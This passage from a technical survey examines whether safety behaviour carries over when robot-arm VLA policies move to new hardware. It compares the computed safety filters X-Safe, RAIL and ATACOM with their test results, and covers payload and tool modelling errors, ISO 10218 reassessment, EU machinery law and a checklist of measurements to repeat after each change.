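and a positive margin counts as safe. With $a = 1$, a robot with $b = -8$ treats a score of 7 as safe, while a robot with $b = -5$ treats it as unsafe. (These values are only an illustration.) Anyone who moved the policy and kept the old numbers would be training it to the wrong boundary.

The questions seem to transfer between robots better than the danger thresholds do. When Tayal and Nambi had a larger model propose new questions to catch dangers that the first set had missed, it proposed similar ones for two structurally different robots. However, the score at which a situation counted as dangerous had to be fitted for each robot. This fits the survey's expectation about meaning and physical limits.

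### The missing before-and-after experiment

Directly measuring whether learned caution carries over to a new robot would require safety-training a VLA on one robot, fine-tuning it for another, and measuring its caution before and after fine-tuning. No study is known to have done this, either among the successors of SafeVLA or elsewhere, though one may exist. *CrossSafe* changes the robot, but it tests a filter rather than the policy itself and involves no fine-tuning. Studies of safety training measure caution in the policy itself, but the published comparisons do not track the same policy across robots.

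Kim and colleagues argue that developers should state in advance which changes require a safety claim to be checked again. They list changes to the robot, its sensors, the action format, the dataset and the policy model. Fine-tuning for a new arm usually involves most of these changes at once. Even an update on the same robot can shift the policy's actions and confidence scores, or the signals that trigger an intervention. They also suggest publishing a "policy card" with each policy to record the robots, hazards and kinds of contact covered in its tests.

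A simple experiment with four conditions would separate the main explanations. The fine-tuning data should contain no people, as in the earlier example of the heavy arm, and the tests should place a dummy hand near the robot's path.

| Policy | Robot | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | Old | Caution before the move |
| Safety-trained, not fine-tuned | New | Effect of the new body alone |
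| Safety-trained, then fine-tuned | New | Caution left after the move |
| Fine-tuned without safety training | New | Caution that the robot would have had anyway |

The second condition may fail because many policies can't do anything useful on a new arm without fine-tuning. In that case, researchers could give the original and fine-tuned networks the same recorded images, convert both sets of outputs to physical units, and compare them. If the outputs match and the new robot still approaches the hand too fast, the cause is the robot's body. If the fine-tuned network's outputs no longer specify a slow approach, the fine-tuning removed that behavior.

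The number of trials needed depends on what is measured. Detecting a rise in collisions from 5% to 10% requires about 430 trials in each condition, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the effect. Measuring approach speed instead can require far fewer. If the original robot slows to an average of 40 millimeters per second near the hand and the new robot slows to 60, with a standard deviation of 20 between runs, about 16 trials in each condition would be enough.

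## Limits computed and measured for each robot

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a filter after it that uses a model of the new arm to compute which motions are safe. The safety margin then comes from that model instead of the policy. Unlike the filter in *CrossSafe*, which had to learn what to avoid from runs on other robots, a computed filter needs no such training. However, it protects people and objects only to the extent that its model matches the real robot.

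### How X-Safe finds room to move

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind. The filter needs the arm's current joint angles, the positions and sizes of the objects around it, and a file describing the arm's links. A physics simulator uses these to check whether a pose would cause a collision. For each joint movement the policy proposes, the filter goes through five steps.

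1. It marks out a small box in joint space around the current pose. On a Franka Panda, the box lets each joint move up to 0.015 radians, a little under one degree.
2. It picks 1,024 random poses in the box and, for a seven-jointed arm, 28 more around the current and proposed poses.
3. It tests every pose for collisions with the objects and with the arm itself.
4. If too many poses collide, it trims the box. From a colliding pose, it searches back towards the current pose for the last free point and cuts off everything beyond that point. It then returns to step 2 with the smaller region, up to 12 times in all.
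5. It shortens the proposed action to fit the region.

The result is a polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents, so a straight movement between two poses in the region also stays inside it. The last step uses the formula

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \frac{d_{\text{region}}}{d_{\text{box}}}\,a,$$

where $d_{\text{region}}$ and $d_{\text{box}}$ are the distances from the current pose to the edges of the region and the original box, measured in the direction of the action $a$. Suppose these distances are 0.006 and 0.015 radians. An action of 0.010 radians shrinks to 0.004. An action of 0.005 would already have fitted, but it still shrinks to 0.002.

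X-Safe slows the arm near an obstacle even when the proposed action is safe. A careful demonstrator also slows down near a shelf, but X-Safe calculates the slowdown from the links of the arm in use, including its elbow.

If the region still fails the test after 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the middle of the region. This happened in about 4% of steps in simulation. When Beaudin and colleagues made the arm stop instead, task success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck close to obstacles.

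### What the probability guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns the share of the region $P$ that would cause a collision:

$$\Pr\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{vol}(P_{\text{unsafe}})}{\mathrm{vol}(P)} > \varepsilon\right] \le \delta.$$

With the paper's settings of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.005$, there is at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of the region is unsafe. For a sequence of $n$ actions, the chance that at least one region exceeds the 2% limit is at most $n\delta$, or 4% for eight actions. The guarantee applies only if every region passes the test.

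The guarantee assumes that actions are chosen uniformly, but a policy doesn't pick poses at random. It may repeatedly head for the same edge of the region, and the unsafe poses probably lie near the edges. Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and defend it by citing the low collision rate in their tests.

The settings raise another question. The proof requires at least

$$M \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\tau^2}$$

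samples, where $\tau = 0.5$ is a constant of the statistical test. This comes to about 2,120, but the paper lists 1,024. With 1,024 samples, the same formula supports a $\delta$ of only about 8%. Unless the test draws more samples than the list suggests, the formal guarantee is weaker than stated, and the measurements are the better evidence.

### X-Safe and RAIL on a simulated Franka

Beaudin and colleagues compared their filter with an earlier one, *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024). In RAIL, the policy plans 32 actions and the robot carries out the first 8 or 16. Before it does, the software calculates a generous estimate of the space the arm will sweep through. It also looks for a safe way to stop from the point where those actions end. If that space touches an obstacle or the software finds no safe stop, the robot follows the stopping plan from the previous round, which the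 software has already checked.

In the test, a simulated Franka had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another.

| Method | Task success | Steps in collision | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps |
| Policy with RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps |
| Policy with X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 steps |

The text of *X-Safe* gives a collision figure of 0.02%, but its table gives 0.04%. At 0.04%, an average run contains about 0.4 colliding steps. The 2% that Beaudin and colleagues take from their guarantee would allow 21 colliding steps per run.

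The policy's own collision rate is surprising because Jung and colleagues, who provided the policy, had trained it on 184 demonstrations, all of them safe. They explain that the policy learned to push the clutter aside. So even on its original robot, it had not learned its demonstrators' caution.

RAIL had no collisions in Jung and colleagues' own experiments. It raised the share of runs that succeeded without a collision from 58% to 68%, but these runs took almost twice as many steps. With a second type of policy, that share fell from 62% to 58%. RAIL's proof rules out collisions, so the 0.8% collision rate in the later test probably means that the simulated arm or scene didn't meet the proof's assumptions.

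The RAIL filter intervenes only when it cannot verify a plan, which happened in 22.5% of steps. The X-Safe filter shortened or replaced actions in 54.2% of steps, mostly by slowing the robot slightly.

### A real arm with an obstacle in its path

For the hardware test, Beaudin and colleagues trained a camera-based policy on 100 demonstrations with an xArm7. They then put a cylinder in the arm's usual path and ran each condition 25 times.

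| Condition | Task success | Runs with a collision | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 64% | Not applicable | 48.9 s |
| Obstacle, no filter | 52% | 25 of 25 | 53.7 s |
| Obstacle, with X-Safe | 44% | 0 of 25 | 96.6 s |

Success fell from 52% to 44%, a difference of two runs that could easily be chance. The extra time is a clearer drawback. In the remaining failures, the filter kept moving the arm away from the cylinder and the policy kept moving it back.

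By the earlier rule for trials without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 12% after 25 runs without one. Another 20 runs, in which the software estimated the cylinder's position from camera images and added 2 millimeters to its size, also had no collisions.

The filter was easy to move between robots because the same statistical settings worked on both arms and only the step size changed. But each arm ran a policy trained for it, so these tests don't show what happens when X-Safe filters the motions of a policy trained for a different arm. Collisions should stay rare, since the filter doesn't depend on how the policy works. Success could fall much further if the policy keeps proposing motions that the new arm can't make.

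### Known obstacles and no people

X-Safe needs the position of every obstacle and assumes that obstacles stay almost still. In one test, a new box appeared while a person was steering the arm towards a bin. The filter could not account for the box until the software had added it to its virtual scene. After that, the filter blocked the direct path, even though the person was trying to hit the box.

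People move too fast for this approach. At 1.6 meters per second, the walking speed that the ISO specification assumes, a person covers 16 centimeters in a tenth of a second. One joint step of 0.015 radians moves a gripper 1.2 centimeters if the gripper is 0.8 meters from the joint. Beaudin and colleagues leave people and other moving obstacles to future work, along with other kinds of harm such as spilling a liquid. A robot that works near people would still need speed and separation monitoring, or a limit on contact force.

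X-Safe therefore replaces only the learned safety behavior that keeps the arm clear of objects. It doesn't calculate how hard to grip a cup or how slowly to approach a person's hand.

### Written constraints and separate checks

Other filters can enforce more kinds of limit if an engineer writes them down. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, put a safety layer called ATACOM behind Octo, a general robot policy, and had a real arm play air hockey. The layer needs a model of how the robot responds to commands,

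$$\dot s = f(s) + G(s)\,a,$$

and a list of constraints in the form $g(s) \le 0$, such as keeping the end effector on the table surface and each joint within its range. It then changes any command that would break a constraint into one that moves along the edge of the permitted area.

In the same experiment, Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned Octo on safe demonstrations of the game and tested versions from 10,000 to 50,000 training steps. Without the layer, the violations grew with more training, but with it the robot kept within the constraints and scored more often. The violations show that safe demonstrations of a task can fail to produce a safe policy, and that more training can make the policy less safe. They don't show that Octo lost safe behavior it had before fine-tuning, because it had probably never learned to play air hockey.

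Both $f$ and $G$ depend on the robot's masses and joints, so a new arm needs a new model. Tölle and colleagues write that finding a concept of safety that applies across robots is an open research question.

In the design by Zhong and colleagues described in the first section, robots share a learned predictor, but each has its own fixed test of eight checks. The checks cover the space the robot sweeps through, joint positions, speed and acceleration, balance, slopes and steps, stopping distance, collisions between the robot's own parts, and forbidden areas. The stopping check requires that the robot can still brake safely from wherever the approved motion ends. Adding a robot means writing its specification and verifying its safe stop again, without retraining the predictor.

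In 600 simulated episodes per condition, the policy alone had collisions in 18%. A simple geometric check lowered this to 11%, the full set of checks to 4%, and the checks together with the learned ranking to 3%. The checks took 14 milliseconds, while a full decision took a median of 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer. The robot can therefore run the checks at every step without waiting for the predictor.

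Actions that pass the checks can still cause harm. In the same experiment, 7% of episodes had a collision when the software chose at random among actions that had passed. The design is mainly meant to work on several kinds of robot, but Zhong and colleagues haven't yet tested this.

### How a wrong payload or tool defeats the checks

A computed limit is wrong if the model behind it is wrong, and the software gives no warning. For the 30-kilogram arm in the earlier collision example, the contact formula allows an approach to a trapped hand at up to 0.26 meters per second when the gripper is empty. If the arm is carrying 10 kilograms that nobody has entered in the controller, the controller enforces the same speed limit, but the formula predicts a force of about 360 newtons for the actual load instead of 280.

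The stopping check can fail by a wider margin. With a 5-kilogram payload, the 12-kilogram link described earlier needs 26 centimeters to stop when moving downwards at 1 meter per second. Software that assumes an empty gripper would let it move at that speed only 10 centimeters above someone's hand.

X-Safe's collision test doesn't include mass. Suppose the same link takes 20 steps per second, each of 0.015 radians, so its tip moves down at 24 centimeters per second. The tip needs about 0.2 centimeters to stop when the link is empty and 1.5 centimeters with the payload, which is more than the 1.2 centimeters it covers in one step. This is a calculation for a simplified arm, not a test result, but it suggests that a heavily loaded arm could overshoot a pose that had passed the filter.

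A tool missing from the robot's model causes errors in both distance and speed. Suppose someone mounts a 20-centimeter whisk on a gripper and doesn't add it to the model. A filter that keeps the fingertips 5 centimeters from an obstacle lets the whisk reach 15 centimeters into it. If the fingertips are 0.8 meters from the turning joint and limited to 0.25 meters per second, the end of the whisk can move at 0.31 meters per second.

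The arm's effective tool also changes whenever it picks up an object. Jung and colleagues allow for this by changing the constraints during the task. The gripper may touch a can while picking it up, but while the robot places the can, the software also counts any contact between the can and its surroundings as a collision. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects would have to estimate their size and weight, or assume the largest and heaviest object it might lift.

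RAIL has a less obvious setting of this kind. To estimate how far a joint can turn between two checks, it uses the bound

$$|\Delta q| \le |\dot q|\,t + \tfrac12\,\ddot q_{\max}\,t^2,$$

and it takes the largest acceleration $\ddot q_{\max}$ from the demonstrations plus a small allowance. For example, with a joint speed of 0.5 radians per second and checks every 0.1 seconds, a value of 2 rad/s² gives 0.06 radians. If a new arm accelerates at 6 rad/s², the true figure is 0.08. At 0.8 meters from the joint, the estimate is then 1.6 centimeters too small.

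### One worst-case limit for all robots

A much simpler option is to limit every robot to a speed that is safe for the most dangerous one. The table shows how much this would slow the other robots, using the contact formula for a hand trapped against a tabletop.

| Basis for the limit | Highest speed | Time to move 60 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Light arm, effective mass 10 kg | 0.32 m/s | 1.9 s |
| Heavy arm with payload, 25 kg | 0.20 m/s | 2.9 s |
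| 60 kg, the highest estimate from the UR10e impacts | 0.13 m/s | 4.5 s |
| 60 kg and the limit for sustained contact | 0.07 m/s | 9.1 s |

Under the strictest of these limits, the light arm would take almost five times as long as it needs to. Applying the limit only when someone is near would add less time, but the robot would have to detect people reliably.

Anyone can check a single limit against a speed log, and an undeclared payload does no harm as long as it falls within the worst case the limit was set for. But somebody has to know that worst case, and a company's next robot may be heavier than any it owned when it set the limit.

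Moving slowly also leaves many hazards in place. An arm moving at one centimeter per second can still crush a trapped hand, because the force depends on its motors and controller. A slow arm can also grip too hard, drop its load or bring a knife to a toddler. ISO (2025) gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which is more harmful to handle than a large box of paper tissues. A speed limit would be the same for both. If the limit covers only the gripper, the elbow of a nearly straight arm can still move several times faster.

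A worst-case speed limit is therefore most useful as a temporary measure. Engineers can run a new robot at that speed while they measure its stopping distances and contact forces, then set limits that suit it.

### Reassessment under ISO 10218

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the risk assessment depends on the whole setup. According to ISO, risks vary with the robot, its safety functions, how it is integrated, its programs, and how people use and maintain it. A new policy changes what the robot does, so it can reasonably count as a change to the task program, which the standard treats as part of the application.

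Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers the robot itself. It includes a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and lists changed or added parts among the topics for the robot's instruction handbook. Part 2 covers complete applications. Its contents list has separate clauses for setting the payload and the tool center point, which is the point on the tool that the controller tracks, and another for verifying the settings of safety functions and the limits on contact with people.

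The standard also specifies how reliably a safety function must work. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, designers can use the default level for each function or do their own detailed risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex containing these levels informative, but ISO's contents list marks Annex C, on the performance of safety functions, as normative.

A research filter can prevent collisions in tests and still not meet such requirements. Beaudin and colleagues ran X-Safe on a desktop processor and a consumer graphics card. Their results show that the algorithm works, but not how often the computer running it would fail.

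### Substantial modification under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* sets safety requirements for machinery sold or put into service in the EU. It replaces the older Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that there is no transitional period.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine, including assessing and declaring its conformity. (Non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.) Article 3 defines such a modification by several conditions, all of which must hold:

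- Someone changes the machine "by physical or digital means" after its sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

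The word "digital" means that a new policy can count as a substantial modification, but the last condition excludes many changes that matter for safety. Suppose a company fine-tunes a policy and the arm now approaches people faster, though still within its existing speed limit. This may increase the risk, but it is probably not a substantial modification if no new protective device is needed. Mounting a sharp tool probably is one if the company has to connect a laser scanner to the safety controller as a result. Updates that the manufacturer planned for do not count, even if they increase the risk. Authorities may interpret these cases differently.

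Under a stricter rule, importers and distributors take on the manufacturer's obligations if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

A company that moves a policy to a newly bought arm may count as the machinery's manufacturer from the start, rather than as someone modifying it. The European Union also defines a manufacturer as anyone who builds machinery and puts it into service for their own use. ISO treats a robot without an application as partly completed machinery, so combining an arm, a gripper and a policy into a working application may count as building the machinery.

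The legal test determines who is responsible for the machine. An engineer can't use it to decide when to measure again, because much smaller changes can make an old measurement invalid.

### Measurements for each change

Engineers should measure the robot before they test the policy, because the filter's limits depend on those measurements. Some checks take only minutes. Engineers can detect a wrong tool length by touching a known point with the tool. They can detect an undeclared payload by holding the arm still in a few poses and comparing the measured joint torques with the model's predictions.

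The policy needs its own test because a good filter can hide the fact that the policy has become less safe. In the air hockey experiment, the robot with the safety layer stayed within its limits while the policy underneath was getting worse. A log of how often and how strongly the filter changes the policy's actions would show this. If the filter intervenes much more often after an update, and the robot, tasks and filter settings are the same, the policy has probably become less safe.

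The table below combines the standard's topics with the failures described in earlier sections. When several things change at once, each relevant row applies, and the final tests should use the complete robot.

| Change | What to measure again | What to reset |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Stopping time and distance of each joint at several loads, speeds and extensions; contact force near the base and farther out; clearance of the elbow and forearm along the task's paths | Robot model, speed limits, separation distance |
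| Gripper or tool | Length, shape and weight; grip force at several openings; contact force and pressure at the tool's edges | Tool center point, collision model, force setting |
| Payload | Joint torques at rest compared with the model; stopping distance with the heaviest object, moving downwards; slipping during an emergency stop | Payload setting, collision threshold, grip force |
| Cameras or person detection | Camera position; delay between a dummy hand appearing and the arm stopping; missed detections | Camera calibration, separation distance |
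| Force or touch sensors | Reading with no contact; reading under a known force; delay | Sensor zero and scale, contact threshold |
| Action scaling or control rate | Actual speed of the gripper and elbow for a fixed set of policy outputs | Normalization statistics, speed cap |
| Controller or stop settings | Force on a blocked gripper; peak and remaining force after a collision | Stiffness, stop settings |
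| Policy | Approach speed and clearance near a dummy hand, before and after the change; how often the filter intervenes | Training data or policy version; limits if the task has changed |
| Workspace or obstacles | Positions and sizes of obstacles; places where the arm could trap a hand | Obstacle model, forbidden areas |
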